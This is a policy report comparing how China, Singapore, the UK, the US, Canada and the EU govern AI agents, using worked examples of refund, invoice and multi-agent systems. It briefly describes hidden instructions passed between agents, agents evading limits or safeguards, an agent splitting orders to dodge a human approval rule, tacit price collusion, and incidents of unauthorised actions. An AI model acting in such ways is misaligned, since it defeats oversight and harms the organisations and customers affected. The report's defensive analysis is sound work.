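None of this applies to the retailer, because it is not a federal department and does not make administrative decisions. It can still use the questionnaire, since the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* is open-source software that anyone may adapt. If the retailer's answers came to 65 points, mostly for personal data, its refund agent would be at 38%, which is in Level II. But many of the questions would fit badly because they were designed for people's dealings with the state.

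### China's five grades

Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework set out principles for grading risks by the setting in which an organisation uses the AI, the system's level of intelligence, and the scale of its use. SESEC lists the five grades as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Scale is a useful addition to IMDA's factors, which don't include the number of people affected. An agent that misreads the refund policy does far more damage at a national chain than at a single shop.

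Sheehan and Singer find the grading system relatively high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and note that regulators in each sector are meant to adapt it. The standards committee TC260 has since started to fill in the details with a draft national standard, released in July 2026 and summarised by the business publication China Briefing. Companies would first classify an application by its setting, task and capabilities. They would then grade it by the probability and severity of its risks, and the highest result would determine the overall grade. The draft is open for comment until September 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method*.

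An application's grade would also limit which partners a company could use. In a draft practice guide of January 2026, TC260 proposes separately assessing the maturity of each organisation's AI safety work. Every organisation that builds, installs or runs an application would need a maturity level at least as high as the application's grade. A company would have to replace any supplier that fell short and did not improve. A marked change in the application's setting, intelligence or scale would trigger new tests of its safeguards, and if they no longer worked, the company would return to the planning stage.

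The refund agent has no official grade yet. It would probably get a middle grade, since it handles personal data and money but can hardly endanger anyone's life. Under the draft standard, if a leak of customer records counted as a considerable risk and wrong refunds as a moderate one, the whole agent would be graded considerable.

### A higher limit, or a move into lending

Suppose the retailer either raises the agent's limit from $500 to $5,000, or keeps the limit and lets the agent decide which customers may buy on credit. The second change matters more in the European Union and South Korea because lending is one of the uses their laws single out. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives practical examples to help companies decide whether a system is high-risk.

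| | Refund agent with a $500 limit | Limit of $5,000 | Also decides on credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: NIST | No class; the retailer sets its own tolerance | No class, but the retailer should reconsider its tolerance | No class; existing lending laws apply |
| Singapore: IMDA | No class; several factors point to a high impact | No class, but a higher impact | No class; stricter expectations if the retailer is a financial institution |
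| Canada | Not covered; Level II if the retailer scores 65 points voluntarily | Not covered; probably still Level II | Not covered; possibly Level III |
| China | No official grade yet; probably a middle one | Higher only if wrong refunds become the gravest risk | Probably higher, depending on the financial regulator |
| South Korea | Not high-impact | No change | High-impact if it could significantly affect customers' rights |
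| European Union | Not high-risk, though customers must know they are dealing with a machine | No change | High-risk if it assesses individuals' creditworthiness |
| UK, Japan, Australia, India | No class in the general guidance | No change | No class in the general guidance; existing financial rules may apply |

The higher limit would raise the cost of the fraudster's 1,000 refunds from $500,000 to $5 million, but it would probably not change the agent's class anywhere. The European and Korean laws mainly protect people from AI, and a retailer that loses its own money has mostly harmed itself. A company therefore cannot rely on an agent's legal class to decide how much the agent may spend.

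On Canada's questionnaire, the agent would need 21 more points to reach Level III. Raising its refund limit is unlikely to add that many, but letting it make credit decisions might, because the questions cover effects on people's rights and economic interests, and how long those effects last.

In Singapore, the guidance a lender would use to judge AI risk depends on whether it is a financial institution. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025). Institutions would have to make their safeguards proportionate to how material they judge the risks to be, Fintech News Singapore reports. Another framework, which MAS wrote with banks and technology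 companies, covers agents that approve credit or initiate payments, and sets out how to authorise their actions and when to involve a person. A bank with such an agent would consult both documents. A retailer that lets customers pay in three instalments may not be a financial institution, in which case it would use IMDA's ten factors instead.

### How a total hides one grave risk

A common objection to scoring is that severe harm to people may not be enough to produce a high total, and Canada's questionnaire illustrates this. A system that scored all 52 points for impact and none for anything else would reach 31% of the maximum and count as Level II, or "moderate". Such a system is unlikely to exist, since one with that much power over people's lives would also score points for the type of decision and the data. But full marks for both impact and decision still come to only 36%. To get a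 high total, the system would also have to use sensitive data or be complicated.

One remedy is to let the worst score override the overall score. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as reversibility, autonomy and the sensitivity of the data. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest of three tiers. In one example, a system that advises people on decisions averages 1.42, below the 1.5 threshold for medium risk, but it still goes in the high tier because it works with regulated data, such as patients' records. China's draft standard follows the same logic with its highest-and-strictest rule.

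The drawback is that many agents end up in the top tier. Of the seven types of agent that Liu and colleagues assess, four are high-risk and none is low-risk. Even a tool that only suggests the next line of code is rated medium. Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that this will discourage useful products. They reply that early warnings lead to better products in the long run, but offer no evidence. A more immediate problem is that a manager with 40 high-risk agents can't use the label to decide which one to examine first. China's five grades might reduce this problem if assessors use all five.

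An organisation could also use both numbers, the worst score to decide which safeguards an agent must have and the total to decide which high-risk agents to review first. By contrast, the average in Liu and colleagues' scheme never changes an agent's tier, because an agent with a 2 anywhere is already medium and an agent without a 2 or a 3 averages exactly 1.

### Guesses that look like measurements

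Numbers can make a guess look like a measurement. If the retailer puts the chance of the overnight fraud at 1% a year, the expected loss is $5,000 a year. At 10%, it is $50,000. The retailer has no good reason to prefer either estimate, but the lower one might justify doing nothing and the higher one might justify a new safeguard.

Even scores that don't involve probabilities depend on the scorer. Liu and colleagues admit that different users may reach different results, and their own example shows this. They define transaction agents as able to make purchases and payments, but give them a 1 for authority to act, the score for agents that can only read or advise. A 3 is for agents with full authority to carry out transactions. An assessor who gave the example a 3 would move it from medium to high risk. Assessors could disagree about the retailer's agent in the same way, because it is unclear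 whether authority up to $500 is "full".

Dayos largely avoided the problem by leaving probability out. Its staff could answer the remaining questions by looking at the systems involved. The drawback is that a mistake that happens daily counts the same as one that happens once in ten years. This seems a sensible compromise for a new agent with no track record, and a company can add error rates once it has the logs to calculate them.

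### Designing for a lower class

A threshold gives people a reason to end up just below it. China Briefing suggests that companies design products and human oversight around a target grade, since changing a live application later will cost more. This can be what regulators want. For example, customers are safer if the retailer gets a lower grade by stopping the agent from reading whole customer records. It is harmful when only the paperwork changes, as when a department at 61 mitigation points interprets one more question generously to improve its score. TC260's proposed rule on partners would give companies another reason to seek a lower grade, because they could then use less mature and probably cheaper suppliers.

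Fraudsters can exploit thresholds too. Once they know that the agent pays up to $500 without approval, they will ask for $490.

Canada counters gaming mainly by publishing departments' answers, which journalists and the people affected can then challenge. The officials in charge have also revised the scoring over the years and call the assessment a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. But a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. If a supplier refuses to explain how its algorithm works, the system can therefore look safer than one whose supplier was open about its flaws. IMDA makes the safer assumption and rates the risk higher when a supplier isn't transparent.

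## What limits and human oversight do they ask for on a single agent?

After assessing an agent's risk, an organisation must still decide what the agent may do and what a person must approve first. Governments largely agree that each agent should have few permissions, its own identity, a closed-off environment to run in, and a named person who answers for it. They differ on which tasks agents should be given and how to divide decisions between people and software.

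Suppose a food wholesaler uses an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the order and the delivery note, enters it in the accounts and schedules the payment. On a normal day it schedules 1,000 payments.

### Which tasks should an agent have?

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the strictest advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with CISA and the NSA in the United States, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It came out on 1 May, according to NCSC New Zealand's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued its own edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), in July.

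The six agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive job needs doing at all. For example, if the wholesaler's clerks copy every invoice into a spreadsheet that nobody opens, it would be safer to stop the copying than to give it to an agent.

The agencies may mean this advice as a starting point, since they tell organisations in their conclusion to begin with low-risk tasks and deploy agents in stages. They also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which would hardly be necessary if agents did only low-risk work. Taken literally, the advice would rule out the invoice agent, which handles bank details and moves money.

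Singapore's IMDA is more permissive. Its examples of good practice include an agent that runs a company's payroll, although IMDA warns against running an unmodified version of the assistant OpenClaw in systems that handle sensitive data or payments.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) co-wrote the May guidance. It has also advised organisations to start small and plan for failure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. On 20 August it published interim advice that also covers riskier agents with considerable autonomy. The advice followed several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, and formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

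### Permissions

The main limit in the Singaporean, British and joint guidance is least privilege, an old computer security rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. IMDA gives the example of a coding assistant that may not need to search the web because it already has the latest software documentation. The invoice agent has to read orders and delivery notes, add entries to the accounts and schedule payments. It has no reason to read personnel files, delete invoices or change a supplier's bank details.

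ASD's ACSC and its co-authors describe how organisations drift away from this rule. In their scenario, to avoid delays, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. An intruder who gains control of one minor tool can then do everything the agent can, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The agencies therefore want the system to check an agent's permission at each request and to withdraw any extra access as soon as the task ends. They also want to prevent agents from changing their own permissions.

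Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, applies similar limits to its payroll agent in one of IMDA's case studies. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employees' records the agent can use, which expenses it can accept and the most it can pay out in total. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside those limits. The agent works with reference codes and never receives salaries or bank details, so it cannot leak them. Terminal 3 sells this kind of infrastructure and gives no error rates. The cap on total payments limits how much the company can lose in one month, but it doesn't show that each employee got the right amount.

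Payroll suits this method because the task is much the same every month. IMDA acknowledges that existing authorisation systems typically use fixed permissions, while an agent on a more open task may need different ones as it works. For example, an assistant organising a conference might need the calendar in the morning and the company's credit card in the afternoon. The organisation can grant both at the start, which gives the agent too much access, or have someone approve each extension, which may take up much of that person's day.

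The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, sorts its agents into five levels of agency. It gives agents at the lowest levels a quick review and those in the middle an impact assessment. Before it allows the higher levels, MSD is adding software that enforces its policies while an agent runs. By default, it lets agents that come with a supplier's product work only within that product, because the supplier may not have tested them thoroughly on other companies' systems.

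### An identity for each agent

Permissions only work if the system can identify who is making a request. If the invoice agent logs in as the wholesaler's finance manager, it has all her permissions, and the records show her paying 1,000 invoices a day. The IT staff also cannot block the agent without locking her out.

IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, through a mathematical check that is very hard to fake. The organisation should issue all identities from one central system, link each one to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and record the capacity in which the agent acts. An entry in the wholesaler's log might show that the invoice agent scheduled a payment at the request of a clerk, Maria, under permissions that the head of finance granted in March. If the payment is wrong, the company can ask Maria about the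 request and the head of finance about the permissions. A link to a supervising agent is weaker, because the company still has to find the person responsible for that agent.

ASD's ACSC and its co-authors also ask for a register of approved agents. The system refuses any agent not on the register, and staff periodically compare the register with the agents actually running, which in a large company may well reveal a few forgotten ones.

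IMDA also has a rule of thumb that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. If Maria can approve payments of up to £1,000, an agent acting for her should have the same limit. This is harder to enforce when an agent has broad permissions of its own and takes instructions from many people. In an example from the joint guidance, an agent that installs security updates can change files across the company's devices, and it deletes the firewall's logs because an employee without authority over them asked it to. The system should have checked the employee's permissions as well as the agent's. IMDA notes that current authentication systems are usually designed for a single user and don't easily handle agents that act for several.

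In the United States, NIST was still gathering basic information in February 2026. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence asked industry how AI agents differ from other software agents and what information should identify one. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the proposed project would look for ways to trace an action to the agent's identity and then to the person who delegated the permissions. It would adapt existing identity standards rather than invent new ones.

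NIST then published a series of posts on the subject, including Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) in August. NIST now holds that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and entitlements, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them. It warns that shared credentials make it unclear who is accountable, particularly in payments and health records, where nobody should be able to deny an action later. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) addressed the design of the systems that manage these identities.

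China is considering agent identities that work beyond a single company. According to Geopolitechs' translation of the Implementation Opinions on agents, the authorities plan to explore registration platforms that list each agent's identity, developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. The wholesaler can already use its own register to see which agent acted. With such a platform, a supplier could also check whose agent had emailed it. The NCSC has a similar aim in encouraging organisations to label their agents' outgoing traffic so that outsiders can identify it. Some companies will be less keen on a national platform because it might also show the authorities who runs which agents.

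### Where the agent runs

An agent with the right permissions can still behave unexpectedly. The NCSC therefore says that agents should always run in a sandbox that limits which systems they can reach (Turner, *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*). The organisation should block network connections by default where possible and allow only those the task requires. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes the NCSC's four levels of network access, which would affect the wholesaler as follows.

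| Level | What the agent can reach | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything on the internet | Has no need for this much access |
| 2 | An approved list of destinations | Can reach the accounts system, the bank and the email service |
| 3 | Only the service that runs its model | Can check invoices that staff have placed in the sandbox, but cannot pay them |
| 4 | Nothing outside, because the model runs in the sandbox too | Same as level 3, and no invoice leaves the company |

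Heaton points out that an agent with read-only access can still leak what it reads if it can also send data out. He thinks the approved list prevents such leaks. That seems a little optimistic for the invoice agent, which could still email one supplier's prices to another through an approved service.

The NCSC treats every credential an agent holds as adding to the damage the agent could do. It advises giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime. An intermediate program can also add the credential to a request, so that the agent never receives it. The NCSC suggests running a new agent in office hours at first, when more people are around to notice a problem, and moving to nights and weekends once the safeguards have proved effective.

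### Who decides what

China, Singapore and the United Kingdom each have a scheme for deciding when an agent must ask for approval before taking an action that its access limits allow.

| | What the scheme sorts | Categories, from most to least human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| China: Implementation Opinions | Decisions | Reserved for the user; needs the user's authorisation; the agent decides alone |
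| Singapore: IMDA | Ways of working with an agent | A person approves every action; approves significant steps and can take over at any time; approves only critical steps or failures; observes, perhaps with an audit afterwards |
| United Kingdom: NCSC | Deployments | In the loop: a person approves actions first; on the loop: a person monitors and can intervene; out of the loop: no human review |

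Singapore's first three levels differ in how often the agent needs approval, but all three would count as "in the loop" in Britain because a person approves at least some actions beforehand. The British scheme is more precise about agents that act without approval. Singapore's last level covers both an agent that a supervisor watches live and one whose records an auditor reads a week later, though only the supervisor could stop a payment in time.

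The British terms are easy to confuse. Turner describes a person "on the loop" as someone who monitors and can intervene, but Heaton appears to use the term for someone who approves each step. A company that writes "human on the loop" into a contract should also specify what that person does.

China's scheme is probably the most useful for writing an agent's rules, because it classifies individual decisions, and one agent can face all three kinds. The wholesaler might reserve changes to bank details for its staff, require authorisation for payments above £5,000, and let the agent pay smaller invoices that match the order and the delivery note. The Opinions don't specify which decisions belong in each category, but IMDA's advice can help with that. It recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, for irreversible ones such as payments, and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery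 route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own limits. ASD's ACSC and its co-authors insist that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide when the agent needs approval.

The Opinions also say that users should keep the right to know what an agent does autonomously and to make the final decision about it. These rights are of little use once a payment has gone out. The wholesaler could therefore hold all payments until four o'clock, so that staff can check the day's list and cancel any that seem wrong.

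This right belongs only to the user, so it does not help a supplier whose valid invoice the agent rejects or a family whose housing claim an agent refuses. Canada's rules protect such a family better, since a person must make the final decision in federal systems at Level III and above.

### When approval becomes a formality

If the wholesaler required approval for all 1,000 payments a day, and a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each, the reviews would take eight hours and 20 minutes. That is longer than a normal working day, even without breaks or calls to suppliers about odd invoices. A reviewer under pressure might spend only ten seconds on each payment, which would cut the total to under three hours but leave barely enough time to open the delivery note.

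IMDA describes two problems with human approval. Alert fatigue comes from too many requests. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially when it has been reliable before. Sending fewer requests reduces fatigue but may not reduce automation bias, which can get worse as the agent improves, because reviewers who rarely see mistakes are unlikely to expect them.

Suppose the wholesaler asks for approval only when a payment exceeds £5,000 or goes to a recently changed bank account. This might leave 60 payments a day to review. At five minutes each, the reviews take five hours, and the reviewer can compare each invoice with the order. The agent makes the other 940 payments without review. If 1% are wrong, that is about nine errors a day, so the wholesaler still needs a daily spending cap and regular checks on a sample.

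In another of IMDA's case studies, Tencent describes a similar arrangement for the coding assistant CodeBuddy. It can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, which lasts for one session. Permission to run a command can last for the whole project, though the system asks again if a later command looks suspicious. Users can loosen the settings for low-risk projects, which saves them many interruptions but also lets tired engineers turn off checks meant to catch the mistakes they make when tired.

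IMDA also recommends short, clear requests that state the risk, instead of long logs. The reviewer may need to edit a complex plan rather than just accept or reject it, and the organisation can require a written reason for high-risk actions. CodeBuddy adds a plain-language explanation to complicated commands. An engineer can check the explanation against the command, but someone without programming experience has to trust it. IMDA therefore wants reviewers to have expertise in the subject, and warns that a model's written reasoning may not accurately explain why it acted.

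Approval also covers only what the reviewer sees. X0PA, a recruitment software company, has people approve the shortlist and the final choice of candidate. Recruiters who look only at the shortlist will miss a good candidate the agent ranked 200th. X0PA trains them to recognise typical failures, such as misreading an unusual career path, but to use that training they have to look at some of the rejected applications too.

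The override rates and response times that IMDA suggests tracking don't show on their own whether approval still works. A low override rate may mean that reviewers approve requests without checking them or that the agent makes few errors, and telling the two apart requires an independent estimate of the agent's errors. At 60 requests a day, the wholesaler's reviewer sees 1,200 in 20 working days. If she rejects six, her override rate is 0.5%. If a separate audit then finds that 5% of the proposed payments were wrong, she should have rejected about 60 and missed at least nine in ten of them. If the audit finds that only 0.5% were wrong, she may have caught every error.

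Response times have a similar weakness, because a reviewer can leave a request open for a minute without reading it. A more direct test would be to add a few false invoices to the queue and count how many she catches, much as airports test X-ray operators by projecting images of weapons onto their screens. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from their colleagues'. The wholesaler should interpret such differences carefully, since a reviewer who rejects far more payments than the others might be the only one reading the requests.

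The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. The Act doesn't limit how many approvals one person can handle, so a deployer could give one employee 1,000 a day and still argue that the oversight is adequate.

Organisations also have to decide what happens when nobody is available to approve an action. IMDA recommends refusing it by default, and ASD's ACSC and its co-authors similarly want agents to stop and pass uncertain cases to a person. If an agent is paying an invoice, stopping costs at most a late fee. Stopping is more dangerous if the agent controls the cooling in a vaccine store, where a simple automatic routine may need to take over. The six agencies allow for this by recommending that a system keep some of its functions when others fail.

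### Rules in the prompt and rules in the system

An organisation can write a limit into the agent's instructions or build it into the software around the agent. The wholesaler could set most of its rules either way.

| Rule | In the prompt | Enforced by the system |
|---|---|---|
| Known accounts only | "Pay only approved suppliers" | The payment service rejects any account that is not on the list |
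| Approval for large sums | "Ask before paying more than £5,000" | The payment service holds larger payments until a manager releases them |
| No deletions | "Never delete an invoice" | The agent's login has no permission to delete |
| Courteous emails | "Be polite to suppliers" | No fixed rule covers this, though a second model can check the emails |

IMDA and the NCSC prefer that the system enforce limits where possible, mainly because a model may not follow its instructions. If 50 invoices a day list an unapproved account and the model follows its instruction 99% of the time, it will pay an unapproved account about once every two days. The payment service applies its rule to every request, whatever the model's assessment of the invoice.

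Instructions can also get lost during a long task. Software may compress the earlier part of the agent's working text to make room, and the NCSC warns that this can remove important constraints. It suggests repeating critical instructions but tells organisations not to "rely on prompting alone". IMDA adds that different users tend to write their prompts differently, whereas an organisation can define a system-level safeguard once for everybody. Such a safeguard is also easier to check than a model, which can answer correctly a hundred times and still get the next answer wrong. The wholesaler can send the payment service a test payment to an unlisted account and see whether the service blocks it.

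Much of this enforcement takes place in the "harness", the software that connects a model to its tools and carries out its requests. The Australian Signals Directorate has issued separate guidance on how the harness affects security, governance and operational risk (ASD's ACSC, *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*). Two products built on the same model can differ greatly in safety because of their harnesses, so a buyer who asks only which model a supplier uses will miss much of what determines the product's safety.

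Prompts are still useful. The NCSC wants instructions to state what the agent should achieve, what it may do and when it should stop and ask. IMDA suggests having the agent summarise its understanding of a task before it starts, which can reveal misunderstandings that access rules would not catch. For risks that are hard to define in advance, such as harmful content, IMDA considers model-based safeguards the most effective in some cases. It refers readers to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's addendum on securing agentic AI, finalised in June 2026, for a longer list of safeguards.

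Experts disagree about how much protection hard limits can provide. According to Geopolitechs, many American experts worry that agents could get round limits on their resources, while many Chinese experts think this unrealistic because people can always cap an agent's computing power and credit, restrict its access and shut it down. The Chinese experts have a good case for the invoice agent, which cannot spend more than the bank allows. Their argument is weaker for capable agents that write and run code, because it depends on somebody having set every limit correctly. The NCSC warns that an agent may discover weaknesses in the safeguards around it, and recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks that each layer still works.

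## What do they say about several agents working together?

Governments have written much less about groups of agents than about single ones. Singapore's IMDA gives the most detail, describing how organisations arrange their agents, what can go wrong and a few remedies. China and the United States are working mainly on the identities and protocols that agents with different owners would need to interact. Most other national frameworks cover AI systems in general. The European and South Korean laws have no separate category even for a single agent, so readers have to work out for themselves what changes when several work together. IMDA notes that researchers are still studying the extent to which groups of agents create new kinds of risk.

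### Three ways to arrange agents

The food wholesaler could divide its invoice agent's job among several agents. IMDA describes three simple patterns for doing this.

In a *sequential* arrangement, each agent's output becomes the next one's input. One agent might read an invoice, a second compare it with the order and the delivery note, and a third schedule the payment. In a *supervisor* arrangement, one agent coordinates specialists and calls on them only when needed, such as a foreign currency agent for foreign invoices. In a *swarm*, agents work at the same time and pass work to each other. If stock went missing, one agent could search the delivery notes while another read suppliers' emails. IMDA suggests a sequence for well-defined tasks and a swarm for open-ended ones, and accepts combinations of these arrangements. The accounting firm PwC, for example, drafts internal reports with three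 agents that work mostly in sequence but can go back for more information.

Dividing the work among several agents can make a system safer because each agent gets only the permissions for its own part. In a system that pays invoices, for example, the agent that reads them is the most exposed to hidden instructions, and it no longer needs access to payments. But it still sends messages to the agent that has that access, and those messages may include an attacker's instructions.

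IMDA's account of the risks draws on work that the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, did with support from Australia's industry department. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) links the ways a group of agents can fail to how the group is organised. When a supervisor agent divides a task among specialist agents, the specialists generally cannot see the whole task, so they are poorly placed to notice if it has been divided badly. A swarm does not depend on a single supervisor, but it is prone to groupthink.

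### Cascading errors and shared blind spots

In one of Reid and colleagues' invented cases, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads a chart and reports demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500. The purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books trucks and warehouses in three states. A person would probably have questioned a tenfold jump, but agents typically accept another agent's output and build on it.

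Small error rates also compound from agent to agent, just as they do across one agent's steps. If ten steps each succeed 98% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten succeed in only about 82% of runs.

The failures may not be independent, because agents built on the same model tend to fail on the same inputs. This helps when agents work in a chain. If each of ten steps failed 2% of the time, but always on the same runs, 98% of runs would be free of mistakes. It hurts when an organisation uses agents to check each other. Three independent fraud checkers that each miss 10% of frauds would together miss only 0.1%. If they all miss the same frauds, they could together miss the full 10%.

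Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse. They distinguish it from conformity bias, in which agents talk each other into a wrong answer. IMDA's list of multi-agent risks includes neither. This omission matters because a company that buys all its agents from one supplier may well think it has several independent opinions.

Agents can also fail together because they receive the same information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of nine agents had to spread their requests across services. Each agent received a number, which was the same for all nine agents in some groups and different in others. The full set of numbers and prompts was identical for both kinds of group. For two of the four models, the groups with different numbers did much better, even though agents in both kinds of group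 chose each service at nearly the same overall rate.

### Sprawl, miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Agent sprawl* happens when departments create agents without central control. Suppose someone on the wholesaler's marketing team builds an agent that emails price lists to other departments, then leaves the company. The agent keeps sending last year's prices, and a newer sales agent treats them as current. A central register of agents would help staff find the old agent and switch it off.

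More agents also mean more possible interactions. In one of IMDA's case studies, Stability Solutions, a data infrastructure company, runs 26 agents around the clock across almost all its functions. They form 26 × 25 ÷ 2 = 325 pairs, and a 27th agent would add 26 more. Many pairs may never communicate, but the company has to know which ones do. If 25 of the agents could communicate only with the 26th, a supervisor, the company would have 25 links to watch but would depend heavily on that one agent.

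*Miscoordination* can arise even when each agent acts correctly on its own understanding. Reid and colleagues imagine an agent that manages an electricity grid and reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is out of immediate danger but cannot yet take a full load. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes "stable" to mean repaired and tells residents to use power normally. They all switch on their appliances, and the substation fails again.

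*Conflict* comes from goals that clash. In another of their cases, a retailer has one agent that keeps products in stock and another that limits the money tied up in stock. When the second begins to delay orders, the first marks them all as critical. The second then requires the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, and the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Together they have made a human approval rule useless, though neither was told to undermine the other.

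*Collusion* can happen without a secret agreement. IMDA gives the example of pricing agents at different companies that observe each other's prices and settle on higher ones. Suppose two wholesalers sell olive oil, and each has an agent that matches any price cut within a minute. An agent that cuts its price gains a minute of extra sales and then earns less on every bottle, so it soon has reason to stop cutting. Customers pay more, although nobody at either company discussed prices with a competitor. Researchers have studied this behaviour in simpler pricing algorithms and are now studying it in agents built on language models.

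IMDA's last category is *emergent behaviour*, which nobody could predict by examining the agents individually. Reid and colleagues describe a shop whose forecasting agent predicts a 300% surge in demand for retro games consoles. One agent orders a large stock, assuming prices will stay the same, while another raises prices by 250%. Either response might have worked alone, but together they leave the shop with a warehouse full of consoles that nobody will buy.

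### Singapore's remedies

IMDA offers two sample safeguards specifically for interactions between agents. The first is to have agents communicate through structured messages instead of free text. The wholesaler could allow its invoice reader to pass on only a supplier number, an invoice number, a date and an amount. The message would then have no field that could carry a hidden instruction to pay a different account, unless someone added a free-text field such as comments.

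Structured messages are less useful against unintentional mistakes. The figure of 105,000 units is a valid number and would pass validation. They could have helped more in the substation case, because a field for the maximum safe load would have been much clearer than the word "stable", but a designer would have had to think of it beforehand.

IMDA also advises limiting the memory that agents share, so that a false note or a customer's personal data reaches fewer of them. But agents need information about each other's work to coordinate it. Stability Solutions gives its internal agents as much information as possible, partly so that an engineering upgrade doesn't disrupt a marketing campaign. It restricts Howard, the agent that talks to outsiders. Howard has a separate memory, which the internal agents fill with material they consider suitable. Employees also vet outsiders' messages before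 Howard receives them.

That arrangement protects the boundary with the outside world but does little to stop a false note from spreading inside the company. It also relies on the internal agents to judge what Howard may know, which is weaker than a fixed access rule. The company expects human vetting to become unnecessary as Howard improves, but doesn't say what threshold Howard would have to meet.

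Reid and colleagues suggest ways to estimate how likely each failure is, but not ways to address it. They recommend combining simulations, records from real use and deliberate attacks, and comparing the group of agents with a suitable baseline, while increasing its exposure to real consequences in stages. They also warn against convenient measures. For example, counting messages that express agreement as a sign of good coordination would give a very high score to five agents that agree on the wrong forecast.

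### China's intelligent internet

China's Implementation Opinions of May 2026 include a plan for an "intelligent internet", in which agents with different owners could find, identify and pay one another. It would include searchable platforms for registering agents' identities and declared capabilities. According to Geopolitechs' translation, the authorities also want research on trusted connections, lawful payments, security and conflict resolution, and promise to promote national and industry standards for agent interoperability protocols.

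Suppose the wholesaler's agent needs a refrigerated lorry. It might search the platform for hauliers' agents that declare they can book one, check the identity and certificates of the best match, and send a request in the standard format. After the two agents agreed on a price, a payment system would confirm that each had authority to commit its owner. If both owners later claimed the same lorry, some procedure would have to settle the dispute.

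The last step, "conflict resolution", is the vaguest. The Opinions don't define the term, which could mean software that stops two agents from booking the same lorry or a procedure for deciding which company pays. A declaration of capabilities is also only a developer's claim until somebody tests it. Like most of the Opinions, the plan is exploratory, so companies cannot yet build on it.

### The American standards work

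NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. The initiative aims to help industry write voluntary standards and to support protocols that software communities develop in the open. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the National Science Foundation funds work on the security of open-source protocols, while NIST looks for obstacles to their use. The initiative also covers research, including ways for agents to prove their identity to people and to each other.

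NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out plans to request comments on security and identity, then hold meetings with particular sectors from April. NIST's later posts on agent identity, including Booth's, and its draft taxonomy of attacks help establish who an agent is and how someone might attack it, but they don't address misunderstandings between two honest agents.

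NIST has also planned security "overlays" for AI, each a selection from its catalogue of security safeguards adapted to one kind of system. In August 2025 it proposed a set that included separate overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems. It started with predictive AI and circulated an outline for that overlay in January 2026, when the multi-agent overlay was still a proposal. A separate multi-agent overlay makes sense because safeguards for a single agent mainly govern its access to tools and data, whereas a group also needs rules for which agents may instruct each other.

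### State planning or industry protocols

Industry has a head start on protocols. Google's Agent2Agent protocol already defines how agents communicate, and OpenAI, Google and the Chinese payment company Alipay have each published a protocol for agents that buy things. Companies can test and revise these protocols quickly. But a shop may have to support all three buying protocols, and the companies that wrote them have more reason to make buying easy than to help trace who was at fault.

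A state registry could require every developer to give a name and address, which would help victims of fraudulent agents. But it could become a single target for attackers, and it would have limited use abroad unless other countries accepted its identities.

The two approaches overlap more than their descriptions suggest. Geopolitechs notes that Huawei and Lenovo have joined an industry association under the Linux Foundation that works on agent protocols, and that China wants to help write international standards. NIST describes the aim of its industry-led initiative as "cementing U.S. dominance". If the two countries ended up with incompatible protocols, a Chinese supplier's agent might be unable to deal with an American buyer's. Geopolitechs hopes for at least a basic consensus on safety protocols, traceable records and permissions.

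### An experiment with a team of agents

Protocols and structured messages are meant to help agents identify and understand each other, but an experiment from November 2026 suggests that groups can fail for another reason. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine on the same job. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, one of five from Anthropic.

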